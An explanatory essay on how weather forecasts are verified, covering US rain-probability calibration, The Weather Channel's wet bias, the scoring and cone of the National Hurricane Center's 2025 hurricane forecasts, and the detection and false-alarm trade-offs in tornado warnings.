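In June 1965 George Cressman, the Bureau's director, proposed issuing rain probabilities nationwide. Ruth and Huntemann (2017), two National Weather Service staff, write that he assumed forecasters knew enough to predict rain probabilities, the probabilities would be well calibrated, and the public could understand them after "some brief indoctrination". Trials like Philadelphia's supported the first two assumptions. The third was more of a hope. Both forecasters and the public resisted the probabilities at first.

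The nationwide forecasts became official that year, although a Weather Service note, *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation*, dates the system to the spring of 1966. Officials chose 30% as the threshold for mentioning rain in the wording of a forecast, because they wanted forecasters to mention it once its chance just exceeded its normal frequency, about 20–25% in the Eastern Region.

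A national programme produced records like Philadelphia's as a matter of routine, and each record could go straight into a reliability diagram. The meteorologist Edward Epstein worked out in 1966 how much such a record should change a user's trust in the numbers. Wilks explains his method. The user starts with the stated probability $\rho$ and gives it the weight of $L$ past cases. After $n$ forecasts of $\rho$, with rain on $r$ of those occasions, the user should expect rain with probability

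$$\frac{L\rho+r}{L+n}$$

Epstein's own trust in the new forecasts corresponded to $L=10$. At that level, a stated 50% could easily mean a true chance anywhere from 20% to 80%. If a user with that level of trust then saw rain on 20 of 40 days with a 30% forecast, the user should treat the next "30%" as (3 + 20)/50, or 46%. As the record grows, the observed frequency counts for more relative to the user's starting opinion. One half-year of national forecasts in 1980 supplied about 12,000 cases.

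The government later posted scores online. Charts from the Weather Prediction Center (WPC) for 2011 and 2012 give monthly Brier scores for rain probabilities three to seven days ahead. They also show the percentage by which human forecasters improved on the Brier score of automated statistical guidance, which is a harder reference forecast to beat than the long-term average.

### What "a 30% chance of rain" means

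In an official US forecast, a 30% chance of rain means a 30% probability that at least 0.01 inches (about a quarter of a millimetre) will fall at a particular point during a particular period, normally 12 hours. Snow counts as the equivalent amount of water. The forecast does not indicate how long the rain will last, and it does not mean that 30% of the area will get wet. To verify its 30% forecasts, an office checks the gauge reading for each period they covered and sees whether about 30% of those periods were wet.

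The chance of rain somewhere in an area is higher than the chance at any one point. Epstein showed by how much, using a simplified model in which circular patches of rain fall at random on a circular forecast area. If each patch is $Q$ times the size of the area, the chance $P_a$ of rain somewhere in it depends on the chance $P_p$ at a point:

$$1-P_a=(1-P_p)^{(1+1/\sqrt Q)^2}$$

If the chance of rain at each point is 30%, the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area is 35% when the rain patches are a hundred times the size of the area, as in a large weather system. It is 96% when they are a quarter of the area's size, as with scattered showers. Rain somewhere in town on most days with a 30% forecast is therefore not evidence that the forecasts are too low.

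Wilks notes that confusion about what a rain probability means has persisted, even among forecasters. In 1968 a critic named Curtiss proposed that the number should instead be the share of the area that would get wet. Epstein replied that a probability for a point suits users better, and that forecasting the share would give them no new information as long as the same probability applied across the whole area.

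The length of the period matters just as much. Ruth and Huntemann give an example with twelve hourly probabilities that fall from 60% in the first hour to 9% in the last. If rain in each hour were independent of rain in the others, the chance of rain at some time in the twelve hours would be 99%. If the hours were as closely linked as possible, it would be 60%. Real weather falls between these two cases, and how closely the hours are linked changes from day to day.

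Local Weather Service offices also began to post an hourly "precipitation potential index" on the web, and in July 2015 the service added the index's values to the icons on its forecast pages. The index is each hour's contribution to the 12-hour probability, not the chance of rain in that hour. Ruth and Huntemann describe it as hard to verify objectively or explain scientifically. They expected a true one-hour probability to replace it.

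### Murphy and Winkler's studies

In the 1970s Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler studied how working forecasters arrived at these numbers. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports three experiments in four Weather Service offices. In one, forecasters gave a range of temperatures and the probability that the actual temperature would fall inside it. Another compared rain probabilities for points and for areas. The third examined how guidance forecasts affected the forecasters' own rain probabilities.

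Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, brought together results from experiments and everyday operations in the United States. They concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The temperature result matters because it extends beyond the yes-or-no forecasts that offices were already issuing every day. They also reported an average skill score of about 31%, over all forecast periods, for a sample of Weather Service rain forecasts.

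Few other professions could have supplied the data for such a study. A later review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, describes meteorology as the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

### Why the forecasters were well calibrated

The usual explanation is that rain forecasters learn the outcome of each forecast within a day or two and make hundreds of similar forecasts a year, and that their office keeps a written record and can score each forecaster separately.

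Experiments support one part of this explanation, that people become better calibrated when they see how their stated probabilities compare with observed frequencies. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and gave them feedback before the last three. Feedback on calibration improved calibration and reduced overforecasting. Field studies of working weather forecasters in the 1980s also found that this kind of feedback helped. It requires a written record, so the evidence indirectly supports keeping one.

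Forecasters in weather offices learned outcomes quickly, handled many similar cases and were scored individually. None of these studies separated the effects of these conditions, so the role of each is an inference. The Philadelphia results show that the forecasters were well calibrated, but not why. Forecasters also had help from statistical guidance, which may account for some of their later success. A profession that adopted only the scoring, and had slow outcomes and few similar cases, might therefore not become as well calibrated.

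### The Weather Channel, 2004–2006

The Weather Channel is a US cable television network with a popular forecast website. Bickel and Kim checked its rain probabilities from November 2004 to January 2006 in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008). The company did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them from the website every day at 11:30 a.m. Central time. They started with one city in each of the 50 states and dropped eight because the nearest suitable weather station was too far away or at too different an altitude. That left 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts, from the same day to nine days ahead. They compared these forecasts with the government's hourly rain records.

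They could therefore check the company's forecasts without access to its internal data, though Bruce Rose, a Weather Channel meteorologist, helped them understand how it produced the forecasts.

Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but the low ones were not. The company gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions, or about 270 times instead of the 986 expected if the forecasts were calibrated. Chance can't explain the gap, because with so many forecasts the observed frequency should have been within about 1.5 percentage points of 20%. Over all the same-day forecasts, the stated chance averaged 23% and it rained 18% of the time.

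Bickel and Kim plotted the results on a version of the reliability diagram that Hsu and Murphy introduced in 1986, which adds a line halfway between the diagonal and the base rate. A group of forecasts on that line adds nothing to the skill score, because the observed frequency is as far from the stated probability as it is from the base rate. The 20% forecasts lowered the score, because the observed frequency was slightly closer to the base rate of 18% than to 20%.

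The bias was worse from April to September, when same-day forecasts gave an average 26% chance of rain and rain occurred 18% of the time. From October to March, the figures were 21% and 18%. The skill score was 22.5% in the warmer months and 44.3% in the colder ones.

Skill also fell with the number of days ahead, from 36% on the same day to almost zero at seven days, and was negative at eight and nine days. The company's forecasters rarely changed the computer's probabilities beyond six days. For eight days ahead, the website gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Forecasters cannot know enough about the weather that far ahead to justify such a pattern. Among the nine-day forecasts, rain followed between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever the stated probability.

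Poor skill at long range is unavoidable, but poor calibration is not, since a forecaster can always stay close to the base rate.

### The comparison with the Weather Service

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They collected 12.8 million forecasts for 734 US weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010, and added the National Weather Service and the company CustomWeather to the comparison. The table gives the skill scores for the Weather Service and The Weather Channel.

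| Days ahead | Weather Service, Oct–Mar | Weather Channel, Oct–Mar | Weather Service, Apr–Sep | Weather Channel, Apr–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 35.8% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 36.9% | 29.5% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 26.9% | 22.3% | 19.9% |

The two sometimes forecast different 12-hour periods. The Weather Channel's always began at 7 a.m. local time. The Weather Service's began at the same moment across the country, which is 7 a.m. in New York but 4 a.m. in California, so in the West The Weather Channel was forecasting three hours further ahead. The fairest comparison is in the Northeast, where the periods matched, and the Weather Service led there too. In the colder months its skill score for forecasts one day ahead was 49.7%, against 44.1% for The Weather Channel. For three days ahead, the scores were 35.4% and 26.6%. Across nine regions, two seasons and three forecast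 lengths, The Weather Channel was ahead in only 3 of the 54 combinations.

Bickel and colleagues concluded that The Weather Channel added no skill to the free official forecasts but did add value for people in the West, who probably care more about rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. than about rain before dawn.

The Weather Service, for its part, underestimated the chance of rain. Its summer forecasts for three days ahead averaged 16%, and rain occurred 22% of the time. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers scored blank forecasts. The Weather Service's website did not display a 0% chance and seldom displayed 10%, so the researchers counted every blank as 0%. Most users probably read the blanks the same way, but some forecasters presumably meant 10%.

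CustomWeather gave probabilities to the nearest percentage point. The extra precision was usually informative for the first few days, when rain tended to be slightly more frequent after each higher number. Its forecasts for seven or more days ahead were worse than always giving the base rate. When the researchers told the company's founder, he explained that the company was deriving those probabilities from predicted rainfall totals and agreed that the method needed work.

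The Weather Channel still avoided 50%. According to Bickel and colleagues, this was deliberate, because the company believed that people would take 50% to mean that it did not know. But where rain falls on about 22% of days, a 50% chance is a strong statement. The consequences appear in their regional tables, which pool forecasts from one to nine days ahead. In the table that Bickel and colleagues compiled for the Southeast, rain followed a stated 60% less often than it followed a stated 40%. The order was the same in the tables for the Central states, the West and the upper Midwest:

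| Stated chance | Southeast | Central | West | Upper Midwest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | 66% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 44% | 46% | 39% |
| 70% | 86% | 79% | 79% | 73% |

The dip at 60% comes largely from the forecasts for eight and nine days ahead. The computer often gave a 60% chance of rain at that range, but it rained only 31% to 40% of those times.

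In this record, 20% forecasts were only a few points too high. But the 5.5% figure was for same-day forecasts, which the second study left out, so the record does not show that the company had corrected its earlier bias.

### Umbrellas and the "wet bias"

In 2012 the statistician Nate Silver made the phrase "wet bias" widely known, along with a commercial explanation for the bias. Viewers are more annoyed by getting wet unexpectedly than by carrying an umbrella they don't need, so a broadcaster loses less goodwill by overstating a small chance of rain. Silver wrote that the bias was deliberate and that The Weather Channel was willing to admit it. He quoted the meteorologist Rose, who had also helped Bickel and Kim.

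Bickel and Kim had tentatively offered a technical explanation. The company's forecasters did not set the probability directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The program treated everything up to 29% as dry, so its adjustments may not have distinguished 5% from 20%. This fits their finding that the forecasters' changes made the forecasts more skilful overall but introduced considerable bias at low probabilities.

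Both explanations could be true, since a company that sees no harm in a wet bias has little reason to fix a tool that produces one. The evidence for the commercial motive is mostly testimony, because the forecasts show a bias but not whether it was intended. There is firmer evidence that the company avoided forecasts of 50% because of how it thought its audience would react. Rose, Koval and Floehr, in *Are snow accumulation forecasts generally overdone?*, also describe the company as acutely aware that consumers scrutinise its snowfall forecasts.

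Overstating the chance of rain serves viewers poorly, even if they hate surprise rain. Wilks sets out the standard model, in which protection costs $C$ and going unprotected in bad weather loses $L$. Protection pays on average when the probability of bad weather is greater than $C/L$. Someone for whom a soaking is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella should take one when the chance of rain is above 10%. If told 20% when the true chance is 5.5%, this person will carry an umbrella when leaving it at home would be better on average. Someone for whom a soaking is thirty times as bad should take one in either case and gains nothing from the exaggeration. An accurate probability lets each of them decide, and leaving that decision to the user rather than the forecaster was one of the original arguments for probability forecasts.

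### Who checks commercial forecasters

Independent checks on commercial forecasts have been occasional. In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) collected about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City from the Weather Service and the main local media. They asked which forecaster was best and found that the question had no clear answer.

ForecastWatch, a company that Eric Floehr founded, now does much of the regular checking of forecasts. Floehr co-wrote the 2011 comparison, as well as the snowfall paper with The Weather Channel's staff. ForecastWatch collects forecasts from many providers and scores them against observations. Some of those providers are also its customers. The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel's website, has commissioned accuracy reports from ForecastWatch and cites them when it advertises itself as the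 world's most accurate forecaster.

Its competitor AccuWeather publishes similar material, including *Analysis of Combined One to Five Day Out Global Temperature Probability* (2020), which ranks AccuWeather first for temperature, rain and wind. According to AccuWeather, the analysis covers nearly 95 million forecasts from six providers for 1,145 places around the world from 2015 to 2017. The rain comparison has only five providers because the sixth, Foreca, published no rain probabilities.

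AccuWeather had the best Brier score for rain, which is meaningful evidence in its favour. In the summary, it also had the lowest average absolute error for rain probabilities, but this is little evidence of their quality because the measure doesn't square the errors and so rewards exaggeration.

Selection is a larger problem. A company that pays for a comparison, or decides whether to post one, has little reason to publicise a year in which it came third. Even if every number in these reports is correct, readers see them mainly when the publisher did well. The Weather Prediction Center's charts came out every month on a fixed schedule, so a bad month would have appeared alongside the good ones.

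## The yearly report on hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has also published a verification report for every season since 1968. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores the forecasts for 2025. That year the Center predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately than usual but their strength less accurately. It missed both of its goals under a federal performance law.

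### The scoring rules

Every six hours, the Center issues a forecast for each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Tropical cyclones include hurricanes, tropical storms and weaker tropical depressions. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum sustained wind speed, or intensity, at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

A forecast counts only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being forecast. In 2025 the Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts, of which 215 counted at 12 hours, 148 at 48 hours and 64 at 120 hours. Because of this rule, the Center doesn't have to score the position of a storm that no longer exists, but it also means that if forecasters predict a hurricane for Friday and the storm dissipates on Thursday, their mistake doesn't affect the average error.

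When a storm changes unexpectedly or requires a warning between regular forecasts, the Center issues a special advisory with a new forecast. Until 2005, the new forecast replaced the original in the Center's database. The Center now keeps the original and scores it. Forecasters often issue a special advisory when the last forecast has started to look wrong, so the old practice could remove some of the worst forecasts from the record.

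The observation is the "best track", the Center's reconstruction of each storm's position and intensity at six-hour intervals. After the storm, one of the Center's forecasters drafts it from all the available data, including measurements that arrived too late to help with the forecast. The other forecasters and several managers then review the draft. Landsea and Franklin (2013) explain in *How 'Good' are the Best Tracks?* that hindsight helps a good deal. Infrared satellite pictures taken at night can mislead forecasters about where a storm's centre is, and the first daylight picture may show it somewhere quite different, which the Center's staff call a "sunrise surprise".

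The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. The intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

The Center compares these errors with those of two simple models that serve as reference forecasts. CLIPER5, short for "climatology and persistence", predicts a storm's track from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, with no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Decay-SHIFOR5 does the same for intensity. The Center runs both models on the data that forecasters had at the time. Using the best track instead would give the reference forecasts an advantage of hindsight over the official forecasts.

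Decay-SHIFOR5 replaced an older model in 2006. The older model did not account for hurricanes weakening over land, so official forecasts could look skilful merely because forecasters did. In the Atlantic, the new model's errors are about 5–15% lower than the old one's up to 72 hours ahead, so adopting it lowered the Center's own skill scores.

### Error and skill in 2025

The Center's 48-hour track forecasts for the Atlantic missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average, or about 99 kilometres. CLIPER5 missed by 190.6. The skill score is therefore

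$$\frac{190.6-53.4}{190.6}=0.72$$

or 72%. The table compares 2025 with the previous five years.

| Atlantic, 48 hours ahead | 2020–2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official track error (nautical miles) | 58.7 | 53.4 | −9% |
| Reference track error (nautical miles) | 203.1 | 190.6 | −6% |
| **Track skill** | 71.1% | 72.0% | |
| Official intensity error (knots) | 10.0 | 13.7 | +37% |
| Reference intensity error (knots) | 16.5 | 23.1 | +40% |
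| **Intensity skill** | 39.4% | 40.7% | |

The average error of the intensity forecasts rose sharply in 2025, but the reference forecast's error rose even more, which suggests that the year's storms were unusually hard to predict. If the forecasters had been as skilful as in the previous five years, their average error would have been about 14.0 knots, slightly more than the actual 13.7 knots.

By the same reasoning, the track forecasts improved partly because the storms were easier to predict. With unchanged skill, the track error would still have fallen from 58.7 to about 55.1 nautical miles, which is about two thirds of the improvement. In the eastern North Pacific, the Center's track forecasts set accuracy records at every range from 24 to 120 hours. The 48-hour error there was 20% below its five-year mean, but the reference forecast's error was also 11% below its own five-year mean,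 so easier storms explain about half of the gain.

Skill scores can mislead too. At 120 hours, the official intensity error in the Atlantic rose from 13.6 to 20.4 knots, but the reference forecast's error rose more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so skill went up from 31.7% to 46.0%. A reader who saw only the skill scores would think the forecasts had improved a lot, when they were further off than before and, on average, 8.8 knots too low. Cangialosi and colleagues publish both the skill score, which is the better measure of the forecasters' performance, and the error, which is more useful for deciding how much to trust a forecast.

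### Forecasts of storm formation

Every six hours, the Center's forecasters also estimate the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within 48 hours and within seven days. They state the chance in steps of ten percentage points.

Cangialosi and colleagues plotted reliability diagrams for the 664 forecasts of storm formation in the Atlantic in 2025. The 48-hour forecasts were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low when forecasters gave a chance of 70–90%. When the seven-day forecasts gave a chance of 10–30%, storms formed more often than predicted, the opposite of The Weather Channel's bias with low chances of rain. The seven-day forecasts were better calibrated at higher probabilities.

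One season is weak evidence of such a bias. Forecasters reassess the same disturbance every six hours, so one that lasts three days contributes 12 forecasts with much the same outcome. The Atlantic had only 13 tropical storms in 2025, so a few of them could have shifted a point on the diagram. But over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, the Atlantic seven-day forecasts were too low at most of the stated probabilities. In the eastern North Pacific, the 2025 seven-day forecasts were too low from 10% to 80%. This looks like a habit that forecasters could correct by stating higher probabilities.

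### Two missed goals

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires US agencies to set goals and report on them. The National Hurricane Center uses its average 48-hour track and intensity errors in the Atlantic as its measures because forecasts at that range are often important to emergency managers. The goals for 2025 were 52 nautical miles and 10 knots. The Center missed both, with errors of 53.4 nautical miles and 13.7 knots.

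Cangialosi and colleagues describe the track goal as "narrowly missed" and don't explain why. The Center also compares its forecasts with computer models, including one from Google DeepMind that slightly outperformed the official track forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. The comparison is homogeneous, meaning it includes only occasions when all the selected models were available. That leaves 135 of the 148 forecasts at 48 hours, and their official error averaged 49.2 nautical miles, well within the goal. The other 13 must have averaged about 97, so very few forecasts decided the result. The Center could easily have met the goal if it had been allowed to drop awkward cases.

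Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the intensity errors to rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind within 24 hours. This happened 23 times in 2025, only slightly more often than the ten-year average, but there were fewer forecasts than usual, so these cases made up about 10% of the total. The large reference error supports this explanation. The Center would have needed a skill score of 57% to reduce its error to 10 knots, but it achieved 41%.

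However, Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, had given much the same reason for missing the intensity goal in 2024. Rapid intensification is also one of the things people on the coast most need warning of, so a forecast that misses it has failed at something important, even if nobody could have done better.

There is some evidence that the forecasters handle these cases relatively well. For storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, the Center had a higher probability of detection than the computer models available to it, and a higher critical success index, the ratio that Gilbert proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts. But the comparison covers only storms that did intensify rapidly, so a false alarm about any other storm would not have counted.

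Whether the Center meets a goal stated as a raw error depends heavily on the year's weather. The Center warns that in some of the past 20 years its average track error differed from the long-term trend by as much as 50 nautical miles. In 2024 it met its track goal with the lowest errors on record at every range. In 2025 it missed the goal even though its error was 9% below the five-year mean. A goal for skill would adjust for much of this variation, although any target may affect how forecasters behave.

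### How past errors set the forecast cone

The best-known hurricane graphic in the United States is a cone that widens along the storm's predicted path. The Center sets the cone's width from its verification record. Two thirds of its 48-hour Atlantic forecasts from 2021 to 2025 placed the storm within 62 nautical miles of its actual position, so for 2026 the Center draws a circle of that radius around each predicted 48-hour position. It sizes the circles for other forecast times in the same way, and the cone is the area that the circles sweep out along the track.

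| Hours ahead | Atlantic circle in 2025 | Atlantic circle in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 nautical miles | 39 nautical miles |
| 48 | 67 | 62 |
| 72 | 100 | 95 |
| 120 | 213 | 200 |

The circles shrank because smaller errors from 2025 replaced those from 2020 in the five-year sample. A season with larger errors would have widened them. The National Hurricane Center uses five years because a single year's errors depend too much on where the storms went. It notes that years with many storms in the low-latitude trade winds tend to have small errors, while years with many forecasts in the westerlies further north can have larger ones.

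The cone is in effect a forecast of the Center's own error, and anyone can check it. If it is well calibrated, the storm's centre should be inside the circle for a given time in about two thirds of forecasts. When the cone first appeared in 2002, its circles showed the average error over the previous ten years. The Center switched to the two-thirds rule in 2007, so that the size of each circle corresponded to a definite probability.

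At a given range, the circle is the same size for every storm in the same ocean basin, but the Center's track errors tend to be smaller for strong hurricanes than for weak storms. The cone can therefore be too wide for strong hurricanes and too narrow for weak storms while still containing two thirds of all positions. In the same way, forecasts that are wrong in both summer and winter can look perfect when the seasons are pooled. *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025) describes one alternative, a model that estimates the uncertainty of a track forecast directly.

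In 2026, the National Hurricane Center issued an experimental cone alongside the usual one, using ellipses instead of circles. One axis of each ellipse is based on past errors in forecasting storms' speed, and the other on past errors in forecasting their direction. The Center sized the ellipses to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time and asked the public for comments until the end of November.

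### The public archive

In March 2005, the National Hurricane Center (2005) set up a group of web pages because people often asked how accurate its forecasts were. Besides the yearly reports, the pages offer a database of individual forecast errors, which the Center updated in July 2026 to include the 2025 season. The Atlantic track errors go back to 1970 and the intensity errors to 1990. One Atlantic file leaves out tropical depressions, and another includes them but starts in 1989. The Center also provides separate files that split each track error into its speed and direction components, and a guide to the file format.

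A reader can use the individual errors to see details that are lost in an average. The mean track error is higher than the median at every range because a few very bad forecasts, such as those for Philippe in 2023, raise it. A reader can also leave out a storm, choose a different period or test the cone without the Center's help. Bickel and Kim had no such archive when they checked The Weather Channel's forecasts.

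The old yearly reports are less suitable for measuring progress, because each follows the rules of its time. For example, they left out depressions until 2001. The Center has also revised past observations. It raised Hurricane Andrew of 1992 from category 4 to category 5, the top of the scale, which changed the errors of the forecasts for that storm. The Center keeps the old reports online with a warning that their figures may differ from those based on current rules and data. Corrections to the reports are also visible. The cover of *2012 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Franklin, 2013) has a note about a table corrected four weeks after publication.

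The National Hurricane Center does not release all of its forecasts to the public. It began making four- and five-day forecasts in 2001 but did not release them until 2003. It extended its forecasts to six and seven days in 2018, again without releasing them, and the report on 2025 has no scores for them. A trial period is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can't tell from the yearly report how accurate these longer forecasts are.

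### The Center as its own judge

The forecasters who write the best tracks grade their own forecasts and those of their colleagues. They also decide when a system was a tropical cyclone, and therefore which forecasts count. Review by the whole group limits the scope for favouritism but can't rule it out. The Center reported missing its track goal by only 1.4 nautical miles, which is a small piece of evidence in its favour. Best tracks slightly closer to the forecasts would have hidden the miss, and outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed.

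Even an impartial best track depends partly on judgement. Analysts deliberately smooth out short-lived wobbles, so the track may be several miles from a hurricane's known position at a particular moment. They also weigh conflicting measurements. Aircraft supply data for only about 30% of the best-track times in the Atlantic, and the rest depend mainly on satellites.

Landsea and Franklin, who both worked at the Center, asked 11 of its staff in 2010 to estimate the average error in their best tracks. Their overall estimates were about 20 nautical miles for position and 10 knots for intensity. For a tropical storm seen only by satellite, the position estimate was 35 nautical miles, compared with 8 for a major hurricane striking the United States. These figures are a small group's opinions of its own work. Torn and Snyder (2012), in *Uncertainty of tropical cyclone best-track information*, instead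 checked satellite estimates against aircraft measurements and got an intensity error of 10–12 knots, fairly close to the survey's 12–14 for storms without aircraft data.

An uncertainty of 20 nautical miles matters little for a 48-hour track score of 53.4, but uncertainty about intensity is a bigger problem. In 2025 the average 12-hour intensity error was 5.9 knots, smaller than the estimated error in the observation itself. This is possible because the forecast and the best track rely on many of the same measurements and probably share some of the same mistakes. At short range, the intensity score therefore partly measures how well the forecasters agreed with their own later judgement. Other agencies' reports don't necessarily offer an independent check. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, for example, scores the agency's forecasts against storm positions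 from the Center and three other forecasting offices.

Critics have also argued that CLIPER5 and Decay-SHIFOR5 are poor measures of how hard a storm is to forecast. They recommended a consensus of computer models as the reference forecast, especially for judging the forecasters. On the 135 occasions in the homogeneous comparison, the official 48-hour track forecasts had a skill of 74% relative to CLIPER5, which predicts a storm's track from past storms and its current motion. Their skill was about 6% relative to HCCA, a consensus that corrects for its component models' past errors. The 6% figure is closer to what the forecasters added to the models.

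Cangialosi and colleagues reply with an unpublished study of the years 1990 to 2009. If the simple models measure difficulty, the official errors should be larger in years when the simple models' errors are too. In the study, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. For intensity, Decay-SHIFOR5's errors explained 50–69% of the variance at all forecast ranges. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that both models are suitable, if imperfect, for judging a season or longer, but probably less useful for a single storm.

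The reply is convincing for intensity forecasts and for short-range track forecasts, but much weaker for five-day track forecasts, where CLIPER5 left more than three quarters of the variance unexplained. The Center did not make five-day forecasts before 2001, so that figure is based on nine seasons at most.

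## Official targets for tornado warnings

The National Weather Service has goals for how many tornadoes it detects, how many false alarms it raises and how much notice it gives, under the same law as the National Hurricane Center's yearly goals. After 2011 its false alarm ratio fell slightly and it began to miss many more tornadoes. The most likely reason is that forecasters started to demand more evidence before issuing a warning, not that they became worse at recognising dangerous storms.

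### The three measures

Local offices issue tornado warnings for a particular area and period. Until October 2007 the area was a whole county, and since then it has been a smaller zone along the storm's likely track. The service scores the warnings in three ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Goal | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | Share of each tornado's minutes on the ground that a warning covered, averaged over all tornadoes | At least 72% | Not met since 2011 |
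| False alarm ratio | Share of warnings with no tornado | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |
| Lead time | Minutes of notice, averaged over each minute on the ground, with zero for minutes without a warning | At least 13 minutes | Not met since 2011 |

The goals and results come from *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), which the US Commerce Department's inspector general commissioned. Its data end with the 2022 fiscal year. The weather service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to Graham (2026). If it only just met its false-alarm goal that year, about 2,140 of those warnings were false alarms.

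The Department of Commerce (2025) lists a different tornado measure among its weather results for fiscal 2024. It counts the times local forecasters confirmed that a new prediction system had helped them announce a tornado threat to a particular county at least an hour ahead. There were nine, against a target of four. Without a count of the times the system misled forecasters, the nine successes are weak evidence that it is dependable.

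Bewley and colleagues also found that since 2008 the government has wrongly told the public that lead time is the time between the warning and the tornado. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. The lead time was zero by the public definition. The official method averages the notice at 17 one-minute points. The points after the warning had 1 to 9 minutes of notice, for a total of 45, so the official lead time was 45/17, or 2.65 minutes. Overall, the official method makes the average 0.85 minutes longer than the public definition would. Luck can also raise the official lead time, because each extra minute that a fully warned tornado lasts adds 30 seconds.

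### Moving the threshold

A forecaster watching a storm on radar can't be certain that it will produce a tornado, and has to decide how much evidence justifies a warning. Suppose that forecasters examine 1,000 storms in a year, that 100 of these produce a tornado, and that the forecasters sort them by the strength of the evidence:

| Evidence | Storms | With a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 180 | 54 |
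| Moderate | 80 | 11 |
| Weak | 240 | 20 |
| Very weak | 500 | 15 |

Their results depend on the least evidence for which they will issue a warning:

| Threshold | Warnings | Missed tornadoes | False alarms | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 180 | 46 | 126 | 54% | 70% |
| Moderate | 260 | 35 | 195 | 65% | 75% |
| Weak | 500 | 15 | 415 | 85% | 83% |

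If the forecasters move from the moderate threshold to the strong one, they raise 69 fewer false alarms and miss 11 more tornadoes. Their ability to tell storms that will produce tornadoes from those that won't stays the same. No threshold in the table meets both official goals, so the forecasters have to choose between them.

A real gain in skill can improve both measures. If a better radar let the forecasters move ten more tornado-producing storms into the strong group and ten harmless ones out of it, the probability of detection at the strong threshold would rise to 64% and the false alarm ratio would fall to 64%.

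As with Finley's forecasts, the best threshold depends on the measure. Gilbert's first ratio is highest at the strong threshold, while Peirce's measure is highest at the moderate one.

The National Weather Service knew about this trade-off long before 2011. When it explained why it was missing its 2005 goal for false alarms, it wrote that, with the technology it had, a higher rate of detection brought a higher false alarm ratio. It added that emergency managers and the media found more false alarms "tolerable" in exchange for more detections and longer lead times. Figures in the service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) and *NOAA's NWS National Performance Measures* show that it missed the goal by four percentage points in each year from 2004 to 2006, even though the goal loosened from 70% to 75% over that period.

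### The change in 2012

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) is the most detailed study of the record. It uses the service's database of warnings and tornadoes from 1986 to 2016. The official definitions changed during that period, so the study applies one rule throughout and counts a tornado as detected only if the warning came before it touched down. Until 2007 the service also counted warnings issued while the tornado was already on the ground, so it could have scored 100% for detection without ever giving advance warning.

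The official lead time combined how often forecasters warned of tornadoes in advance with how much notice those warnings gave. Before the 2007 change, a tornado without advance warning entered the average as zero, so the average rose when forecasters warned of a larger share of tornadoes, even if the warnings came no earlier. Between 1986 and 2011, the share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from 26% to 70%. The average notice for those tornadoes was 18.8 minutes and showed no trend.

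The pattern changed in 2012, when the share of tornadoes with an advance warning fell to 63%. It fell to 53% the next year, then stayed close to half. Average notice from 2012 to 2016 was 15.6 minutes. Forecasters also began to issue shorter warnings, typically lasting 30 minutes instead of 45.

To find out whether forecasters had lost skill or raised their threshold, Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory. It assumes that the evidence for a tornado follows one bell curve for storms that produce tornadoes and another, equally wide but centred lower, for storms that don't. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, measures how well forecasters can tell the storms apart:

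$$D'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{POD})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{POFD})$$

POD is the probability of detection, and POFD is the share of harmless storms that got a warning. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each value into a position on a standard bell curve. If forecasters change only their threshold for issuing a warning, POD and POFD change but $D'$ stays the same.

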